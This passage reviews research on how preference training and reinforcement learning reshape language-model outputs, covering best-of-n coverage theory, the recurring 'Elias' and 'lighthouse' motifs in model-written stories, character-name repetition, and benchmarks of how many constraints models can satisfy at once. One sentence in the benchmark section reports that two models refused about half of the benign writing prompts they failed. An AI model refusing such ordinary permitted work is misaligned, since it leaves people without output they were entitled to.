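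The selection argument rests mathematically on the fact that a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. If the reference model could never write a story, the ideal trained model couldn't either. But standard language models give every token a nonzero probability, so no story has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose that once in a million drafts the reference model writes a third story, in which the dragon turns out to be the child's grandmother, and that this story's reward is 2. At $\beta=0.1$ the ideal model writes it about 4% of the time. Someone who had read a thousand of the reference model's drafts would almost certainly think that training had created the story.

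"It only reweights" is true of any kind of training. If two models both give every story some probability, each is a reweighted version of the other, with the ratio of their probabilities as the weights. This holds for a base model and its SFT version, and even for a network with random parameters and the base model trained from it. Nobody would say that pretraining merely selects from the output of a random network. The useful questions are how far preference training can shift the probabilities in practice, and in which direction the reward shifts them.

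Real training also only approximates the ideal. Korbak et al. and Dymetman both point out that the network may be unable to produce the ideal distribution with any setting of its parameters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds when developers limit the drift from the reference model by stopping training early. When DPO makes both stories in a pair less likely, the lost probability has to go to other stories, which nobody compared.

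### Best-of-n and coverage

Best-of-n only selects stories. The model writes $n$ drafts, a scorer picks the best, and the model never changes. A story can come out only if it was among the drafts, so best-of-n can make a story at most $n$ times as likely. Preference training has no such limit. At $\beta=0.1$, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one story over another by about 22,000.

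How well best-of-n works depends on coverage, which is how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ with the highest possible reward. For one prompt, the fraction is the average number of drafts that the model needs to produce one of these answers, so a low value means good coverage. The chance that $N$ drafts include no top answer is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$.

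Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure. They take a distribution $\pi$ of good answers and ask how often an answer drawn from it is at least $N$ times rarer under the model:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb{P}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

They prove that a small value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed with roughly $N$ drafts. Low pretraining loss isn't enough. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse.

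Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can do far worse than best-of-n from the same starting model. They construct a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes that answer extremely rare, even though the average reward rises throughout. This can happen when a decent answer is much more common than the best one, because early training strengthens the common answer faster. Once the best answer has almost vanished, training gets hardly any signal from it and takes exponentially long to recover. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak to allow much improvement, and a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after the best answer has lost most of its probability.

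Their remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. A strong penalty then keeps the model close to its starting point in each round of training, but it can still change a lot over many rounds. For story writing, the proof implies that preference training could lose excellent but unusual stories that the SFT model would have written if asked often enough. However, the proof covers an artificial worst case and doesn't show how often this happens to real models.

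### Seven constraints against 39

An idealized example shows how much the selection argument depends on the reward. If the reference model again meets each constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then $0.9^7=48\%$ of its stories meet all the constraints when there are seven, and $0.9^{39}=1.6\%$ do when there are 39. Sixteen drafts therefore contain an average of 7.7 fully compliant stories with seven constraints and 0.26 with 39.

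An editor who picks the best-written compliant story from sixteen drafts usually has seven or eight to choose from when there are seven constraints. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of eight is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. With 39 constraints, there is no compliant story 77% of the time, and when there is one, it is usually the only one. The editor would need about 61 drafts on average to get one compliant story, and 181 to have a 95% chance of one. Atmakuru and colleagues describe this shortage, and their conclusion is right for best-of-n with a fixed number of drafts.

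The ideal result of preference training is different, because it adjusts the probabilities of all possible stories instead of choosing from a limited number of drafts. Suppose the reward measures only prose quality, and compliant stories are as well written as the rest. The share of fully compliant stories stays at 1.6%, but their prose improves as much as it would with seven constraints. If prose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ and the reward equals quality, average quality rises by $s^2/\beta$, however rare compliant stories are. The improvement shrinks only if stories written under many constraints differ less from one another in quality. They may well do so, since 39 requirements leave a writer less freedom, and researchers could check this by scoring many SFT stories for the same prompt at each constraint level.

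A reward for prose alone could also reduce compliance, because cramming 39 requirements into 500 words tends to produce clumsy writing. If half of the non-compliant stories are graceful but only a quarter of the compliant ones are, and a graceful story gets a bonus of $r/\beta=3$, the share of fully compliant stories falls from 1.6% to 0.9%.

A reward that rises with the number of constraints met, however, can increase the share of stories that meet all of them. If each constraint that a story meets adds 1 to $r/\beta$, the exponential factor splits into one factor of $e$ for each constraint met. Because the constraints are independent, the odds of meeting each one rise from 9 to 1 to about 24.5 to 1, a probability of 0.961. The share of stories that meet all 39 rises from 1.6% to 21%, nearly thirteen times as many.

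In an intermediate case, the reward is proportional to the share of constraints met, and meeting all of them gives $r/\beta=7$ however long the list is. Each constraint met still adds 1 to $r/\beta$ when there are seven, but only 0.18 when there are 39. This case is probably closer to the data behind CS4's DPO model, where GPT-4 graded instruction following as a whole.

| What the reward registers | Stories that meet all 7 | Stories that meet all 39 | Compliant stories in 16 drafts (39 constraints) |
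|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 48% | 1.6% | 0.26 |
| Share of constraints met | 76% | 3.1% | 0.50 |
| Every constraint, at full weight | 76% | 21% | 3.4 |

When the reward is the share of constraints met, average constraint satisfaction rises by 6.1 percentage points at seven constraints but by only 1.5 at 39. The second gain is about a quarter of the first, close to the fraction of DPO's gain that remained on CS4's story-based prompts. The match is accidental, since the starting probability of 0.9 is invented and much too high for those models. But the calculation shows that a gain can shrink as lists get longer even if no model is retelling anything, as long as the reward gives each constraint less weight when there are more of them.

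A more realistic starting probability is 0.45 per constraint, since CS4's small models met fewer than half of the constraints when there were 39. Still assuming independence, a story would then meet all of them about once in 30 trillion drafts, too rarely for any editor to find one. A full-weight reward raises each probability to 0.69 but leaves full compliance at one story in two million. If the developers then make the improved model the new reference and train again with the same reward, the odds for each constraint rise by another factor of $e$. After three rounds in all, each probability is 0.94, and 10% of stories meet every constraint. Each round only reweights the previous model's stories, but the final model writes stories that the first would never have written in practice. The calculation assumes that meeting one constraint never makes it harder to meet another and that the network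 can learn each step. Both assumptions are generous for a seven-billion-parameter model writing 500-word stories.

The example also depends on partial credit. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model has to write a fully compliant story before training can reinforce it. Reinforcement learning often uses eight drafts per prompt. Even if a draft had a 0.9 chance of meeting each constraint, 88% of groups of eight would contain no fully compliant story with 39 constraints, compared with fewer than 1% with seven. A reward that counts how many constraints each draft meets would still separate the better drafts from the worse ones in nearly every group.

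Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this difference by training models to produce a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made little progress for 40 training steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They also tried giving partial credit for near misses, based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into the quotation. They conclude that with enough accurate partial credit, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Copying a sentence is far easier than composing a story, but a list of constraints that can be checked separately allows the same kind of partial credit.

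### From the model's stories to its training data

The formula for $\pi^*$ includes the reference model but not its training data, and a reference model can produce far more stories than it was trained on. CS4's SFT model had a self-perplexity of about 3.6 on story-based prompts, so over the 650 or so tokens of a 500-word story it was in effect choosing among some $10^{360}$ stories. A training corpus of ten trillion tokens holds only about 15 billion texts of that length, so almost none of the stories the model could write have been written before.

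This is a weak kind of novelty, because most of those stories differ only in wording. The selection argument is about plots, characters and scenes, and counting token sequences can't show whether those are new.

Sampling settings also narrow the range. Atmakuru and colleagues generated stories with a top-p threshold of 0.95, so at each step the software chose only among the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. An unusual plot turn that begins with a token outside that group can't appear by that route, even though the model gives it some probability. In practice, then, a model's stories do lean toward what its training made likely.

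Coverage theory explains more carefully how training data limits a model. Chen, Huang and colleagues see little hope that pretraining will give good coverage of a task unless good answers are reasonably probable under the distribution that the data came from. But they distinguish that distribution from the texts drawn from it. Their main theorem is about generalization, or how well a model trained on a finite sample covers answers outside that sample. This suggests that a corpus full of sea voyages, romances and dragons can make a new story combining all three fairly likely, even if no document in the corpus combines them.

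The selection argument has two versions. The modest version holds that preference training works best when the SFT model already writes good, compliant stories fairly often. Theory supports this, except when rewards give partial credit. The strong version holds that the trained model selects stories from its training data. That claim needs evidence from the texts themselves, and Atmakuru and colleagues acknowledge that a direct comparison with the training data might be necessary, though expensive.

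### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Results from that method don't transfer directly to preference training, but the two methods can share the same KL-penalized objective.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With one attempt, trained models beat their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment,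 training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that the base model solved in one benchmark and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, they found at least one valid solution. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

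They contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts. This matters for CS4 because the preferred answers in its DPO data came from other models, some of them stronger, so DPO might have worked partly as distillation and taught the model something new. As evidence against this, Clay and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods like DPO tend to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely.

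Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise the score. That training can still make the model's answers more alike and so harm its performance on other problems. They found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but that the model could no longer solve a larger number of problems it had solved before.

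Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. On the AIME 2025 competition, a refined version of this method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3%, while a standard algorithm lowered it to 46.7%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. It's also hard to tell a new ability from a very rare one, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

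*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that both sides can be right, depending on what the starting model can do. The experiments used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu taught three small models to perform each operation almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning to train them to combine the two in sequences of two to four operations. A model earned the reward only if every step was right.

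Before reinforcement learning, none of the three models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two learned nothing from it, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, went on to solve 48% of problems at the first attempt. Qu found that Gemma had been able to solve 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough for it to learn. For one of the other two models, 100 worked examples of combined operations raised the first-attempt success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. Knowing the separate operations wasn't enough, but training could build on a small number of complete solutions.

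A theoretical result also supports this argument. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, improving substantially on the base model may take exponentially many reward checks in the worst case.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. So the claim that the base model could already do something is clear only for a stated number of attempts. By that standard, their evidence is good for the models and training methods they tested, but it doesn't establish a general limit.

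At 39 constraints, CS4's small models handled single events better than interacting plot lines, so they look most like Qu's models before those saw worked examples. If the comparison holds, ordinary preference data would add little, because the SFT model almost never writes a story that meets every constraint for readers to prefer. A few hundred example stories that meet long lists of constraints should then help more than further preference data of the same kind.

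## Whether the favoured stories come from the training data

Atmakuru and colleagues did not search OLMo's training data for the sources of their model's stories. Other researchers have done such searches, but not with CS4's prompts.

A model's stories can come from its training data in three ways. The model may copy wording, or it may retell a familiar plot in new words. It may also learn a pattern from a small part of its post-training data (the data for all training after pretraining, including SFT and preference training) and repeat it far more often than it appears there. The evidence best supports this last explanation, at least for names and settings, and counts against the copying of long passages. The studies below provide only indirect evidence on whether models reuse plots.

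### Copied wording

Base models rarely copy long passages. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) compares text from Pythia-12B, a base model, with its public training corpus. In the model's text, 8% of 2-grams and 93% of 10-grams did not appear in the corpus. Many of the copied sequences were pieces of software licences and boilerplate code.

To see whether post-training changes this, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text someone could piece together from phrases already on the web. Let $\mathrm{uniq}(x,n)$ be the share of words in a text $x$ that belong to no sequence of $n$ or more words found in a reference corpus. The Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of lengths, starting from a minimum $L$:

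$$\mathrm{CI}(x)=\sum_{n\ge L}\mathrm{uniq}(x,n).$$

If the only match of five or more words in the sentence "The old dragon folded its wings and listened to the sea" is "and listened to the sea", then six of the eleven words lie outside the match, and uniqueness is 55% at $n=5$. At $n=6$ nothing matches, so uniqueness is 100%. A text made of long stock phrases has low uniqueness at more values of $n$, so its index is lower.

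Lu and colleagues had GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo continue the opening sentences of passages from novels, using each model before and after post-training. They compared the continuations with RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. The index was 30.1% lower after post-training when only exact matches counted, but 8.9% lower when close paraphrases counted too. They suggest that the models had learned turns of phrase that people prefer, which would affect wording more than content.

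The paper attributes the drop to RLHF, but it compares the base model with the finished one, so SFT may have caused some of the drop. OLMo's finished version had gone through both SFT and DPO. A match with RedPajama shows only that a phrase is common on the web, not that the model copied it from its own training data.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, searched the models' own data and got the opposite result. They defined originality $o$ as the share of a text's n-grams that appear nowhere in the model's pretraining or post-training data, and had GPT-4o rate quality $q$. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2oq/(o+q)$. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18, so original gibberish gets a low score. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, similarly object that n-gram novelty alone ignores whether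 a text makes sense.

The models included OLMo 7B and OLMo 7B Instruct, the first and last models in CS4's comparison. For each task, every model responded once to each of 250 prompts. The novelty scores below are averages over individual outputs, so they differ slightly from scores calculated from the other two columns.

| Task | OLMo version | Quality | New 5-grams | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
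| Completing a story | Base | 0.766 | 37.4% | 0.477 |
| Completing a story | Post-trained | 0.852 | 42.2% | 0.547 |
| Writing a line of poetry | Base | 0.394 | 41.3% | 0.258 |
| Writing a line of poetry | Post-trained | 0.617 | 70.5% | 0.594 |
| Solving a problem with household objects | Base | 0.458 | 52.0% | 0.434 |
| Solving a problem with household objects | Post-trained | 0.620 | 55.9% | 0.560 |

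Post-training raised quality and originality on all three tasks. Raising the base model's sampling temperature made its text more original but eventually much worse. The gain in originality from post-training was small for stories and large for poetry, where the format of the prompts closely resembled that of the post-training data. The stories were also very simple, using only words a small child would know.

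Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that their results disagree with those of Lu and colleagues because the two studies used different reference corpora. That may not be the whole explanation, since OLMo's pretraining data is mostly web text. The measures could also disagree because the Creativity Index gives weight to long matches, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues counted sequences of four to six words, and a model could use fewer but longer familiar phrases. With one pair of models on one side and three on the other, it is unclear whether post-training usually makes wording more or less original. But the share of new 5-grams rose after OLMo's post-training, when it should have fallen sharply if post-training worked by retrieving whole stories from the corpus.

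### The lighthouse stories

The best evidence for amplification comes from Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026). They asked four models for a story using five different prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and repeated each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7B Think version of OLMo 3. Together they produced 20,000 stories totalling 12.8 million words.

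Hamilton and Mimno then had another model extract the characters' first names, their professions and the settings, and used a statistical test to pick out a small group of unusually common words. There were eleven:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor
- one setting, lighthouse

At least one of these words occurs in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" occurs in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. If the next 50 words are included, 98% of the stories contain at least one.

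Published fiction doesn't explain why the name "Elias" is so common in the models' stories. It occurs 2,428 times per million words there, about 900 times the rate in a collection of 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021 (2.7 per million). Amateur fiction doesn't explain the models' lighthouses either. Of 272,600 human stories from Reddit's Writing Prompts forum, 235 mention a lighthouse.

Because OLMo 3's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could count the same words there. They trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text. In tests, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were not fiction. The table gives occurrences per million words for six of the eleven words. Its last column covers only OLMo's stories, since the training data is OLMo's.

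| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

The name frequencies in OLMo's stories seem to be an amplified version of those in the post-training data. "Elara" is the most common of the three names in both, followed by "Elias" and then "Mara", but the gaps are much wider in the stories. "Elara" is twice as common as "Elias" in the data and seven times as common in the stories.

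However, frequency can't explain the rest. "Lighthouse" and "conductor" are about equally rare in the post-training fiction, yet OLMo wrote "lighthouse" some 2,000 times as often as "conductor". Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, about one in 26, contain any of the eleven words, and a model that only imitated those stories would use the words at the same rate.

The words occur in a larger share of stories at each later stage of training, rising from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The SFT data still has the most such stories, with 2,092, compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data. The share is 13.8% in UltraFeedback, which supplied the preferences for CS4's DPO model, but OLMo 3's data includes only 341 UltraFeedback stories.

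The highest share in any large source is 20.4%, in a set of 1,650 stories from data that trains models to follow several constraints at once. That comes to about 337 stories, which would account for nearly all of the 370 in the reinforcement learning data. The other main source for that stage, a general mix of prompts, has a share of only 1.9%. So the rise from DPO to reinforcement learning seems to come from one dataset. Data meant to teach constraint following may therefore also introduce a narrow set of names and settings. The effect is hard to judge, because reinforcement learning scores new text the model writes instead of training it to imitate stored stories.

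The paper's abstract and body differ in emphasis. In the abstract, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data that all current models have probably used, and present the result as a sign of how much influence small datasets can have when combined with powerful training algorithms. In the body, they write that how common these stories are in the training data cannot explain their dominance. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, but leave this for future work.

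The caution in the body of the paper is justified. For DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the preferences would not train the model to favour lighthouses. They also sampled stories only from the finished OLMo model. Sampling the same number from the base, SFT and DPO versions, which are all public, would show at which stage Elara and the lighthouse become dominant.

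A shared dataset also does not easily explain why the models have different favourites. Gemini preferred Elias, GPT preferred Mara and OLMo preferred Elara. Claude hardly used any of the three names, but it mentioned lighthouses more than any other model and gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The training data for the commercial models, Gemini, GPT and Claude, is private, so nobody outside the companies can trace their habits in the same way.

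None of the prompts contained constraints. Hamilton and Mimno mention in a footnote that more complex prompts led to similar behaviour, but they give no figures. A request for "a story" leaves the name, setting and profession to the model, whereas one of CS4's lists might fix the setting and a character's career in its first few lines.

### Character names when the prompt has requirements

A later study, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), used somewhat more demanding prompts. It had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most prompts supplied five pictograms, as an image or a list, and the story had to include all five in the given order.

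They measured the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

With ordinary prompting, the average was 7.3%, about what drawing every name from a pool of 14 equally common ones would give. Models therefore still reuse names when a story must include a handful of elements. The names' popularity in real life doesn't explain the favourites. Leo, the most common name in the French stories, was given to 16.6% of their characters but to only 0.7% of babies in the French register.

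Mozo Quesada and colleagues then gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Repetition among those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but repetition among other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Google's Gemma 3, for example, began naming characters Hemlock. The ban still reduced overall repetition by more than three quarters, so the models favoured the new names much less strongly than the old ones. The names also became less realistic, with the share of English names that appear in official US records falling from 52% to 20%.

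A few thousand post-training stories might explain why OLMo favours Elara, but a model that settles on new favourite names after losing its old ones also seems to have a more general tendency to concentrate on a few. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say that Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse study traced the pattern to its source documents, but Hamilton and Mimno established less than that. The name study did not search any training data.

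Another experiment suggests that the models could already write more varied names. A model first wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed several sets of names and estimated a probability for each set. Drawing one set according to those probabilities cut repetition by 89%, without banning names or training the model further. When a program also rejected names that had already become frequent, repetition fell to 0.4%, and the share of real English names was 44%, much closer to normal.

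### Familiar plots

Stories that share a common name or setting can have different plots. A lighthouse keeper called Elias could rescue a sailor in one story and murder one in another, and the two stories would look alike in word counts. Similarly, the high share of new n-grams in OLMo's stories doesn't show that their events are new.

Comparing meaning as well as exact wording is a somewhat better way to test whether the stories come from the training data. When Lu and colleagues counted only exact matches, human novelists' Creativity Index was 52.2% higher than the models'. When they added close paraphrases, the gap grew to 102.5%. The models' text therefore resembles existing writing more than exact matches alone show. But these paraphrases are of short sequences of words, and a writer can use many familiar phrases in an unfamiliar plot.

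Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared longer passages, using texts by the SmolLM models, which are small and have public training data. They used embeddings to find the 100 chunks in the entire pretraining corpus that were most similar to each text. They then cut the text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, measured how similar each piece was to its nearest neighbour, and divided the result by the typical similarity for human writing from outside the corpus. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as new human text is, and a higher score means it is closer.

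When the models continued human documents, the first SmolLM generation scored about 1, and the second was slightly less original. On tasks with checkable answers, the post-trained models generally scored lower than their base models, meaning their correct answers were further from anything in the pretraining data. This is the opposite of what one would expect if post-training mainly taught models to retrieve existing text.

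But mistakes can also create distance from the training data. The paper's example is a question about what happens if you swallow gum. The base model's answer, that it is harmless, scores 4.88, while the post-trained model's answer, which warns of a blocked digestive system, scores 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both as correct, although the reference answer is that the gum passes through.

The study provides little evidence about plots. It tested no fiction prompts, its largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and it did not separate SFT from preference training. A 500-token passage about a shipwreck might also match other shipwreck passages in the corpus because they share a subject, even if their plots differ.

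A more direct test of CS4's explanation would be to reduce each story to a short list of events and search OLMo's corpus for stories with the same events. If DPO selects existing stories, the DPO model's stories should have closer matches than the SFT model's at 7 constraints. That difference should shrink as the number of constraints rises to 39, as the gain in quality does.

### What a base model can already write

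The selection argument also claims that preference training only changes how often a model writes things it could already write. This claim doesn't depend on finding sources in the training data. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested a similar idea by prompting base models to imitate their post-trained versions. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models with about seven billion parameters and asked them open-ended questions, some on controversial topics.

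The study first looked at what post-training had removed. Five answers from the base Llama 2 to the same general question had an average word overlap of 0.11, compared with 0.34 for the chat version, where 1 means that two answers use the same set of word stems. But the chat model's answers were nearly four times as long, and each tended to cover points that the base model made only across several answers. What the chat answer left out was usually unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model mostly argued for one side, while the chat model more often presented both.

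A long answer can present both sides of a dispute, but that kind of compensation is harder to imagine in fiction, because one long story can't easily replace five different ones.

In the imitation test, the most successful prompt included example questions with the chat model's answers, along with GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the current question. The base Llama 2 then wrote five answers. On the general questions, the closest of the five had an average overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

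Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training captures useful behaviour from the base model without extending it. Their comparison favours the base model, because it sets the best of five attempts against an average pair of chat answers. The prompt also included a summary that supplied much of the content. In a story-writing task, such a summary would give away the plot and leave the base model to supply only the prose.

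## Training with rewards that check the constraints

If CS4's DPO model lost its advantage at 39 constraints because its preference data contained only overall judgments, a reward that checks the constraints themselves should work better. Since 2025, several groups have trained models with such rewards, and those models follow constraints more reliably. Few of the experiments measured whether the improvement lasts as the number of constraints grows.

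### How many constraints newer models can follow

The most detailed measurements of constraint load come from short texts with formal rules rather than stories. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 4,000 prompts with 1 to 12 constraints each, and used a program to check every constraint. One prompt requires a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

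Checking constraints with a program instead of a judge model makes a large difference to the scores. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, scored the same answers both ways. With five instructions, 57% of answers followed all of them according to the program, compared with 82% according to GPT-4o. With ten, the figures were 21% and 66%. GPT-4o missed so many violations that the decline looked less than half as steep as it was. CS4 also used a judge model, so its scores at 39 constraints may be too high, although a plot event is probably easier for a judge to check than a word count.

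Averaged over the 15 models, the share of constraints that Vasileva's models met in a prompt with $k$ constraints closely followed

$$72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

Each added constraint therefore reduced the success rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for prompts with 9 to 12 were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. When prompts had eight constraints, models met 41% of the constraints but met all eight in 5.7% of prompts.

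The averages combine models with very different results. For four of these models, the table gives the percentage of constraints met and the number of constraints at which joint satisfaction first fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Joint satisfaction below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 91 | 80 | 53 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79 | 84 | 66 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 60 | 30 | 18 | 4 |
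| Llama 3.1 405B | 62 | 52 | 43 | 37 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the 15 models, and its joint satisfaction stayed above 50% up to six constraints. For 12 of the models, joint satisfaction fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Success with one constraint was a poor predictor of success with many. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second with one constraint but fell well behind Llama 3.1 405B as constraints were added.

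Vasileva also looked at whether a model that breaks one constraint is more likely to break another. The average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. Vasileva concludes that constraints don't interfere with each other much, and that the rate of meeting all of them at once falls so sharply mainly because many small chances of failure add up.

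Failures cluster somewhat, though. If they were independent, a 41% success rate per constraint would mean that all eight constraints were met less than 0.1% of the time, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Some of that gap arises because the average mixes strong and weak models, but the gap also appears within single models. GPT-5.5 met 86% of constraints when there were six. With independent failures, it would have met all six 40% of the time, but it did so more than 50% of the time. Calculations that assume independence, like the earlier ones for 39 constraints, may therefore underestimate how often a model meets every constraint.

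Some of the clustering has little to do with skill, since a missing answer fails every constraint at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because it had been using up the lower limit on reasoning.

Vasileva then tested three ways of helping models without further training, each on three models. Asking a model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer helped a little. Best-of-5, which counted a prompt as a success if any of five answers met every constraint, moved the breaking point by only one or two constraints. The five answers were nearly always different texts, but the largest gain was about two fifths of what five independent attempts would have produced. Models tended to fail the same prompts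 each time. Best-of-n is therefore less promising for long lists of constraints than the earlier estimate of 61 drafts for one compliant story suggests, because that estimate assumed that each draft would succeed or fail independently.

As the list of constraints grew, models' success rate fell about twice as fast on rules about structure or order, such as the number of sentences, as on rules about wording. Even when the list was long, models could still include a required word or avoid a forbidden one. The small models in CS4 similarly did best with constraints that they could meet by copying something into the story.

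These differences make it hard to state a general limit. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. This fairly weak model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov also surveys earlier tests of how many instructions models can follow at once. In one of them, IFScale, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included 68% of the 500. In another, which used machine-checked rules, almost every answer from five models broke at least one rule once there were 80 rules.

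A required plot event may be more like a required word than a rule about sentence length, so a model that breaks down when given seven of Vasileva's constraints might manage more in a story. But plot events also have to fit together. Vasileva left out coherence and tone because a program can't check them reliably, so these results can't show how the quality of a text changes as a model tries to satisfy more constraints.

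Long lists of constraints can also become impossible to satisfy. Vasileva's software, which filtered out contradictory combinations, rejected about 98% of random combinations of 12 constraints. Formal rules clash much more often than plot requirements do, but nobody ran a similar check on CS4's instruction-based lists of 39 constraints.

### Stories whose requirements arrive one at a time

For stories, the closest recent evidence concerns when a model is given the requirements. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, wrote 160 story tasks in six genres. One asks for a story about an android on a generation ship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must be in the second person, include the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that she is not human, and end with her opening a hidden room full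 of sleeping children.

Six open-weight models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, wrote each story twice. The first way, the model received the whole task at once. The second way, it received the task in pieces over five to nine turns, and rewrote or continued its story after each piece. Judge models scored only the final story, without knowing which way the task had been given. The table gives the averages for 960 pairs of stories.

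| Measure | All requirements at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (0 to 1) | 0.852 | 0.742 |
| Structure and coherence (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Craft (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 2.80 |
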